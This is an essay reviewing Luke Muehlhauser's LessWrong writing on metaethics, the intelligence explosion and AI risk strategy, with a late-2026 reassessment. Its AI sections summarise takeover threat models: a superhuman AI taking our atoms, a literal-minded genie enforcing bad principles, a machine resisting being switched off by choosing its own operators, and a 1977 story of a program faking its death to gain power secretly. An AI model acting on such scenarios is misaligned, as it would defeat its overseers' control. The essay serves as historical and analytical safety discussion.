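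Muehlhauser added in a footnote that this assumes reductionism, roughly the view that everything is ultimately physical or mathematical. Derek Parfit, probably the best-known recent opponent of such views in ethics, held that nobody can helpfully explain the concept of a reason in other words. He thought we can only get people to think thoughts that use the concept, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. If Parfit is right, nobody can successfully taboo the word "reason". Muehlhauser accepted that he and such an opponent would have to discuss reductionism itself.

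### Austere and empathic metaethics

The method so far, which Muehlhauser called austere metaethics, works only if the speaker can say what the words mean. In his example, Alex wants to do what is right but does not know exactly what "right" means. The austere metaethicist tells her that she has not asked a coherent question and offers no further help. The empathic metaethicist offers to study the thinking that produced her question, work out what she wanted to know, and then answer it.

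Muehlhauser thought moral words deserved more analysis than a word like "sound" because they are about what we want, and we often do not know what we want. A powerful AI that rebuilt the world according to our current best guess would probably give us something other than what we want. Defining "right" as Harris does would not help, since an AI could follow the definition perfectly and still leave out things we care about. He therefore wrote that building a Friendly AI requires empathic metaethics. He called austere metaethics easy, and the 2011 posts carry out only that kind.

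### Sawin and the meaning of "water"

The most thorough criticism came on 9 June in Will Sawin's *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. An early version of *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* had said that Muehlhauser would "quickly lose interest" in any "ought" claim that was not about the world as it is. Sawin found this hard to believe, because people observe the world and think about their options in order to decide what to do, and he saw no reason to lose interest at the last step, when they conclude "I ought to do X".

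Sawin argued that some claims are legitimate even though they cannot be translated into other kinds of claims. Someone could accept every statement about the past and still demand a definition of "will" before discussing whether a chair will be there tomorrow. We still talk about the future, even though we cannot restate claims about it as claims about the past. "Ought" claims might be similar, and we need them as well as the physical facts to make decisions.

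The "water" argument opposes defining moral words through an idealised version of the speaker. Suppose an AI is trying to work out what Bob means by "water". Bob may be confused or hallucinating, so the AI gives him all the time, intelligence and other resources he wants. A substance is then water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob finally decides that it is. Sawin accepted this as true but denied that it defines "water". If Bob used it as his definition, he would have to ask what he would decide, which would require asking the same question again, and so on forever. Whether something is water depends on the substance, not on Bob's mind. In the same way, "I ought to do X" does not mean "I would think that I ought to do X if I were smarter".

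The argument works against that kind of definition, but it does not show that "ought" claims are about something non-physical, because water is physical. Sawin answered that a reductionist would then need an extremely long definition of "should", covering everything people value, and that such a long definition for a simple word is suspicious. He added that people who use "should" differently disagree about what is important, and that calling this a disagreement about definitions hides the real disagreement.

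Muehlhauser rewrote the passage about losing interest and credited conversations with two other readers, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. On the main point, he thought Sawin was using "meaning" in a different sense, which relied on psychological assumptions that might be false. Sawin had suggested that people have a part of the mind devoted to "ought", which Muehlhauser found implausible given 30 years of research in psychology and neuroscience. This was a weak answer, because the "water" argument does not require the mind to have such a part.

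Another commenter suggested that philosophers could get around the problem by testing proposals about morality without asking anyone for a definition. Biologists did not ask Mendel what he had meant by hereditary "factors" when they identified them with stretches of DNA. They proposed that the two were the same and found that this made sense of his laws.

### Wei Dai and the digits of pi

Muehlhauser expected Wei Dai to agree once the position was clear. Wei Dai agreed that many uses of "should" can be reduced to physics or mathematics, but raised a difficult case: "Should I consider the lives of random strangers to have (terminal) value?" Terminal value here means value for their own sake. On Yudkowsky's view, the question is about what the asker's extrapolated self would think. Wei Dai objected that this confuses a way of finding the answer with the meaning of the question. We could ask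 our extrapolated selves for the trillionth digit of pi, and the answer might well be correct, but "the trillionth digit of pi" does not mean "whatever my extrapolated self says it is".

Muehlhauser replied by asking what Wei Dai meant by "should". If he meant something like a divine command, Muehlhauser said, the question had no answer. If he did not know what he meant, finding out was a task for empathic metaethics. The reply is consistent with the Sequence but does not address the pi example. However, the example does not undermine CEV as a practical proposal, since an AI could use extrapolation to find out what is right even if "right" means something other than the result of extrapolation.

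Wei Dai then withdrew an earlier concession, which had suggested that when a friend who knows your tastes tells you what you should order in a restaurant, the advice amounts to a mathematical statement about which dish best satisfies your preferences. A couple of weeks later, Wei Dai thought this confused what a sentence means with what a listener can infer from it. If Alice tells Bob that he should wear his rainboots, Bob can infer that there are puddles, but that is not what the sentence means. Reductionism is a view about what exists, and Wei Dai could not see what it implied about the meaning of words.

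In response, Muehlhauser stopped using the word "meaning" and described truth conditions instead. In austere metaethics, these are the conditions speakers would give, if asked, for their statement to be true. In empathic metaethics, they would be the conditions revealed by a full analysis of the thinking behind the statement, which speakers cannot observe in themselves. Wei Dai was not satisfied with either approach. A believer may say that "murder is wrong" means "Yahweh forbids murder", but Wei Dai thought it obvious that it does not. Wei Dai also saw no guarantee that analyzing the thinking behind a statement would reveal its truth conditions. A simple chatbot can produce the sentence "murder is wrong", and examining its program would not show what makes the sentence true. Muehlhauser did not share the intuition about Yahweh, and called the second problem an open research question.

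Wei Dai also pointed out that the "sound" dispute is easy because everyone already understands vibrations and experiences as two different things. Before people understood that, asking them to define "sound" would have produced confused answers, and we may still be at that stage with morality. This seems to me the most damaging objection in the exchange, because it challenges the example on which the method rests. In a later discussion, Wei Dai suggested that the uses of "right" in "the right thing to do" and "the right decision theory" might even have something in common. Muehlhauser doubted that people share such a concept, but agreed that the posts had dissolved only some of the debates around the question people are really asking, and not the question itself.

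### What ordinary speakers mean

A new commenter called asr made the more practical objection that people often change their minds about moral questions without defining any moral words, as many Americans did about official racism during the twentieth century. The commenter wanted a "linguistic meta-ethicist" who could explain briefly what competent English speakers mean by "moral", even if the answer came in several parts. For this purpose, asr thought "It depends" was too cautious an answer and decoding each speaker's brain was excessive.

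Muehlhauser replied that this sounded like ordinary conceptual analysis, and that conversations about morality would go much better if people defined their terms first. When asr complained that "well-being" is nearly as disputed as "moral", Muehlhauser said the post was already too long to unpack such terms. asr then asked for one non-trivial moral question reduced far enough to show that the process works. Muehlhauser answered that perhaps most speakers have little idea what they mean by "ought". The 2011 posts never give such an example.

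asr also pointed to the law, which is full of terms such as "good cause" and "unconscionable contract". Courts cannot taboo them all, and keeping them slightly loose makes it harder for people to exploit loopholes. Muehlhauser had already conceded something similar in a footnote to the May post. If the law bans vehicles from playgrounds, a judge has to decide whether roller skates count. So conceptual analysis has at least one use that Muehlhauser accepted, and asr's modest version of it survives the criticism.

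### Why the Sequence stopped

At the end of August 2011, Muehlhauser said that *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* had finished applying LessWrong's basic lessons to moral philosophy, and that the next task was to summarise a lot more cognitive science. *Metaethics*, a progress report from November, lists eight planned posts. Four were background on topics such as how people form concepts and moral judgements. The others would explain where value comes from, why human behaviour does not reveal a neat set of goals, how to extract people's values from their choices and how to extrapolate those values. Muehlhauser expected to find mostly extrapolation methods that would not work.

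Muehlhauser wrote that progress was slow because of "many other projects". A reader asked whether he could skip the background and just cite it. Muehlhauser was not sure readers would then believe the conclusions, since quite a few of them had a different picture of concepts from the scientists who study them. His literature-review method had become an obstacle, because each argument required another summary first. Another reader no longer expected the posts to help with winning at life, and Muehlhauser replied that they were for "hacking away at the edges of the Friendly AI problem".

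### The 2017 sequel

Muehlhauser never published the promised posts on empathic metaethics. In a late 2017 note on the Sequence, he acknowledged this and offered a substitute adapted from a report for the Open Philanthropy Project. He now treated a moral judgement as a forecast of what one would value after learning more facts, considering more arguments and so on.

To keep this from becoming wishful thinking, Muehlhauser imagined someone scanning his brain and running thousands of copies of it on computers. The copies would spend what felt to them like an age gathering evidence, having new experiences and arguing with copies of people who hold other values. Then they would advise the original Muehlhauser, who would be free to ignore them. He did not think anything like this would ever happen, but the scenario gives the forecast a definite subject.

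Present intuitions count as evidence for the forecast, but some deserve more weight than others. Muehlhauser compared them to scientific measurements, where a curve that passes through every point usually predicts badly because it fits the errors too. Disgust at spiders, for example, may be an error. To find other errors, he suggested asking how a practice would seem to someone born in another century or to an intelligent alien. Past changes of mind are also evidence, although it is hard to know what caused them. He also proposed making checkable forecasts, such as what one will think about a case in two months.

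This is useful advice for someone who is unsure what to value, but it is not the analysis promised in 2011. It predicts where reflection would lead without explaining the thinking that produces moral questions. Wei Dai's objection applies here, because a forecast of what someone would value may be good evidence about what is right without being what "right" means. Two months is also a very short test for a forecast about ages of reflection. It is also unclear whether the copies would agree. Muehlhauser noted in an earlier comment that Yudkowsky never really argued that people's values would converge, and the sequel does not argue for it either.

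### Fifteen years later

Philosophers still disagree about metaethics. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. In 2009 the figures were about 56% and 28%. The 2020 survey came more than five years before the deadline, but a shift of six points in eleven years does not suggest that the problem is about to be solved.

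Muehlhauser could fairly object to this test. The Sequence treats pluralistic moral reductionism as realism in one sense and anti-realism in another, so the survey may partly reflect how philosophers use those words. Muehlhauser also hoped the posts would be useful to send to people confused about the standard debates, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was still linking to *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* in March 2025. But the prediction also fails by Muehlhauser's own standard, which was to have answers in time for advanced AI. The posts say that this requires empathic metaethics, and Muehlhauser described the 2017 sequel as only "initial thoughts" on one possible approach.

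## The intelligence explosion essays and the AI strategy series

While the metaethics posts were stalling in late 2011, Muehlhauser was writing essays on a separate website about machines that surpass human intelligence. They began as *Facing the Singularity* and came out as a short book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, in 2013. Muehlhauser predicts on the opening page that machines will overtake people "sometime this century", and calls this the most important event in our history. (An early version had "Earth's history", and a reader asked whether it would really matter more than the origin of life.)

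### From Good's paragraph to a call for donations

According to *My Own Story*, the first of the 15 chapters, Muehlhauser found a 1965 paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good on LessWrong around mid-2010. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. Muehlhauser looked for counterarguments for a week, decided that Good was probably right, and read Yudkowsky for a month before he began posting on LessWrong. This contradicts the common account that he moved from self-help to AI.

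If so, the worry about AI is older than every post in the self-help series. Muehlhauser wrote this account after taking over the Singularity Institute from Michael Vassar in 2011, and he may have tidied it up, as people do with conversion stories. But it fits his early metaethics posts, which were already about AI. One reader of an earlier version noticed that Muehlhauser said an intelligence explosion followed from beliefs he already held, but did not explain which beliefs or how it followed from them.

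Muehlhauser also raises the awkward objection that he, a former evangelical Christian, may have lost one mission to save humanity and simply found another. He treats this as real but limited evidence about himself that does not settle whether the claims are true. Some readers thought the personal story was a mistake, because "it's like a religion" was already the most common criticism of the idea.

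Chapters 2 to 5 are about rationality, and *Not Built to Think About AI*, from December 2011, explains why they come first. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed sixteen times as many. Everyone's examples of superhuman AI come from fiction, where the heroes need a chance of winning, but Muehlhauser expected people to have no chance against a real one. For most goals, "whether it be proving the Riemann hypothesis or maximizing oil production", a superhuman AI could use our atoms for something else and would expect us to resist.

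The same chapter warns that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening together, and so are too quick to expect that AI will turn out well. This bias can also make them overestimate the chance of disaster, since the case for disaster also depends on several things being true together, and anyone who has seen *The Terminator* has a vivid example in mind.

Chapter 7 taboos the word "intelligence" and replaces it with the ability to achieve goals in many environments, relative to the resources used. Jaan Tallinn suggested "given initial resources" instead, because a capable agent will acquire more. Muehlhauser thought this was fair but didn't change the text because the qualification would break the flow. The next chapters prepare the reader for the idea that minds far more intelligent than ours are possible and that nobody will step in to save us. *Don't Flinch Away* asks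 readers to face unwelcome conclusions. One reader replied that believing this conclusion would oblige them to give up most of what made life enjoyable, which was "not very reassuring". Chapter 12 is on the complexity of human values. Muehlhauser was unhappy with the first version of chapter 13, on the intelligence explosion, and withdrew it to rewrite it.

*The AI Problem, with Solutions*, from March 2012, says what to do. Muehlhauser describes a race between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe, with capability well ahead. The remedy is "differential intellectual progress", which means speeding up the safety work relative to the rest. Two of the technical problems give an idea of what this involved:

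- An AI that rewrites itself should first check that the new version will still pursue its goals. If it relies on formal proof, it runs into Löb's theorem. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the AI cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does.
- An AI's goals refer to things in its picture of the world. If it learns better physics and replaces that picture, the old goals may no longer refer to anything definite.

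The advice for everyone else was to persuade influential people and donate to organisations such as MIRI, which Muehlhauser was running when the book came out. One reader thought the plan was hopeless because people had failed to control the side effects of energy production, even though those arrived slowly.

The last chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, describes what a good outcome could be like. A reader corrected its claim that the average human once could not expect to live much past thirty. That average was low because so many infants died, and a fifteen-year-old might well have reached sixty. Another reader, thinking of sad music, suggested changing the chapter to promise an end only to involuntary suffering.

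### The argument for academics

Muehlhauser also made the case in a form that academics could cite. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, written with Anna Salamon, is the second chapter of a 2012 Springer volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor and colleagues. It makes three claims:

1. Human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100.
2. If it arrives, much greater machine intelligence will probably follow.
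3. If nobody controls that process, it could destroy everything we value. A controlled one could do enormous good.

The second claim rests on a feedback loop. Once an AI is better than people at designing AI, each improvement also improves the designer. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes this passage and contrasts it with the software engineer Ramez Naam's argument that we already use our latest technology to build the next generation. Naam is right that the loop is not new, but people are still part of it, and they do not get faster when their tools do. How much the loop speeds up depends on how much of the work still has to wait for a person or a slow experiment.

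In the reply printed after the chapter, the economist Robin Hanson denied that AI creates a special problem. He argued that the conflict Muehlhauser and Salamon feared comes from "the general fact that accelerating rates of change increase intergenerational conflicts". In his view, our descendants will have values we dislike whether or not they are machines, and faster change means we meet more of them. Comparing machines to human descendants is useful, but I think it understates the difference, because children inherit most of their psychology from their parents and a machine need not inherit any of it. Hanson also expected a slower and more gradual explosion than Yudkowsky did.

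*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a companion chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) in the same book, explains why the difference could be so large. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, ask for a set of moral principles and enforce them literally throughout the universe. If we ask for maximum pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If we ask for minimum suffering, it painlessly kills everybody. If we ask it to satisfy everyone's desires, which conflict both between people and within each person, the easiest method may be to rewire us all to want nothing except to lie on the ground. They recommend theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions, the family that includes CEV. Their conclusion depends on the genie's literalness as well as its power, because a machine that understood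 and cared about what we meant would not make these mistakes.

### The strategic analysis, post by post

In early 2012 Muehlhauser started a series for people who already accepted all this and wanted to know what to do. The introduction to *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis* gave a reading list and some sample questions. Muehlhauser argued that we have to work out the consequences in advance because nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep the best one.

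The most useful discussion of the plan was in the comments. In *What are your most important disagreements with other FHI/SIAI people?*, Wei Dai questioned a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival. The researcher doubted that anyone would finish Friendly AI in time, and wanted to steer careless projects towards Oracle AI, which only answers questions. People could experiment with an Oracle, whereas the theory behind a Friendly AI has to be right the first time. Wei Dai thought an Oracle would be much easier to turn into a dangerous AI than into a Friendly AI, which would still require someone to solve ethics. Another commenter worried that Oracle safety rules would persuade AI developers that the problem was solved. The researcher answered that getting them to admit there might be a problem was "over 90% of the battle".

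The researcher also recalled that colleagues at FHI estimated the risk by multiplying separate probabilities for AI arriving this century, for a rapid takeoff if it did, for disaster if it took off, and so on. Each was between 20% and 80%, and the product was roughly 10 to 20%. For example, three steps at 70%, 50% and 45% would give about 16%. But three steps at 20% give less than 1%, and three at 80% give 51%, so modest disagreements about each step can change the result greatly.

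The second post covered the history of concern about AI, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to the Singularity Institute's new donor database. Its long section on Yudkowsky annoyed people. One reader laughed out loud at the heading with his name, and another compared the tone to a high school textbook discussing George Washington. But Muehlhauser was also quite critical of Yudkowsky, calling his *Creating Friendly AI* "both frustrating and brilliant" and listing dozens of earlier works it could have cited. One reader said they felt 20 to 40% less hero worship after reading the post.

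Readers also objected to the post's claim that LessWrong's discussions had led to some of the "most advanced" work in decision theory anywhere, and the wording was changed to "most interesting". A programmer made the deeper criticism that Yudkowsky had never built practical AI. The programmer argued that people without that experience imagine a machine that predicts the result of every possible action and picks the best. There are far too many possible actions for any real machine to do this, however fast, so a real machine's behaviour would depend heavily on the shortcuts it used to find candidate actions.

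The third post, *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (2012), stops at 1993 and is still the most useful part of the series. Many arguments that readers associated with Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, turn out to be much older:

| Year | Writer | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler | Machines will replace us as the dominant beings, so we should destroy them all |
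| 1947 | Jack Williamson | Robots told to keep people from harm take over every part of life |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | Machines that design better machines need the aim of serving people |
| 1966 | Dennis Feltham Jones | Two superpowers race to build intelligent computers, and one computer takes control |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | Switching off the power may fail, because the machine could choose its own operators |
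| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan | A program fakes its own death so that it can gain power in secret |
| 1982 | I. J. Good | We might build the machine first and ask it to solve ethics |

Wei Dai doubted the post had been worth the time, because knowing who thought of something first does not tell anyone what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that assistants had done most of the work and that the history might reduce hero worship. There had also been a remote chance of finding a good forgotten idea, but none turned up. Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser later worked, kept a copy of the page dated 31 May 2016.

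In the comments under the timeline, Muehlhauser gave 75% odds in May 2013 that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would go on sale between October 2013 and April 2014. By September he had moved the range to March 2014 to June 2015. The book appeared in July 2014, outside the first range and inside the second.

*AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered* followed on 1 April 2012 and listed 25 questions. Some are about the world ("How hard will a takeoff be?") and others about what to do ("What can we do to reduce the risk of an AI arms race?"). A few concern the research itself, such as which open problems are safe to discuss in public. Another, which returns to Good's suggestion from 1982, is what people must work out for themselves and what they could leave to an AI. Muehlhauser did not try to answer any of the questions in the post, but invited readers to pick the three to five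 easiest.

### Karnofsky's critique and the search for strategists

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he did not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He thought that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would still be extremely dangerous, because its designers could easily get something wrong. He also thought the Institute had neglected "tool" AI, which works out an answer and shows it to the user without acting on it, as Google Maps does with a route. He thought the Institute's scenario needed too many separate assumptions, and added that the organisation had little to show for its years of work and few impressive endorsements.

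Muehlhauser largely agreed that the last criticism had been true in the past, but pointed to changes under way. The history post had already listed some of these, including better bookkeeping, a first strategic plan, and more peer-reviewed papers due in 2012 than in the previous eleven years combined. Muehlhauser thought the objections about AI were mostly wrong, but conceded that the Institute had never answered them clearly in writing. In a short later comment, Muehlhauser wrote that tool AI looks like a safe design from a distance, and that the complications appear only when someone tries to work out the details.

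Karnofsky later took the subject very seriously. In *Transformative AI issues not just misalignment*, he expects the relevant kind of AI to arrive this century. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommends Bostrom's book to interested readers.

Muehlhauser's other series of 2012, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, described projects that donors could fund, including strategic research. Wei Dai asked why neither the Institute nor LessWrong had produced any good strategists. Muehlhauser answered that learning everything a strategist needs took too long, and he agreed that the work was "bogged down". The Institute planned a scholarly wiki on AI risk, perhaps within two years. Muehlhauser wrote of the larger problem, "Right now I expect to fail."

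Wei Dai then asked how anyone would combine so many different arguments into a recommendation. Muehlhauser could have put them into a probability tree like FHI's, but doubted that a tree full of made-up numbers would help much. A few smaller questions were ready for calculation, such as what past jumps in technology imply about a self-improving AI. Wei Dai thought many of the others might never be, such as how confident a small team working in secret could be that its design was correct. Wei Dai knew no way to get that number except to invent it. The range from under 1% to 51% supports their caution. The later essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and calls such forecasts highly misleading. But with a tree, people can at least see which step they disagree about.

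By then the strategy series had stopped. Muehlhauser blamed other priorities and the lack of clear write-ups of the basic material, much as with the metaethics posts. That material was mostly in the heads of Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute. Muehlhauser tried paying people to interview them and write up the notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself.

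In 2013 MIRI chose to emphasise mathematics instead, partly because mathematicians can quickly prove themselves useful. Wei Dai thought it was crazy to face the future when only two or three people had thought hard about it. Wei Dai argued that newcomers needed to catch up only with what was public, not with what Yudkowsky and Shulman privately knew, which seems right to me. Wei Dai's strategy posts were well received on LessWrong, although Muehlhauser believed insiders had already considered most of the ideas in them.

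### The claims in late 2026

The first of Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims, that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI by 2100, now looks cautious because AI agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The feedback loop behind the second claim exists in an early form, since AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. It is still unclear how far the loop will go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years, and discusses the risks of AI-enabled autocracies and new weapons as well as loss of control.

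The third claim is harder to check because it concerns a machine far more powerful than people that pursues only its goal. The image of AI as a literal-minded genie fits current models poorly, since they usually interpret requests as intended. But they may not reliably act on those intentions, and methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

Some of the 25 questions have become practical. One question in the 2012 list is whether any Oracle AI is both safe and feasible. Companies have since moved beyond question-answering systems and Karnofsky's tools, and now sell agents that act, often in large teams. Another question, about arms races, is a single sentence without notes. Several American companies are now competing for the lead, with Chinese developers some months behind.
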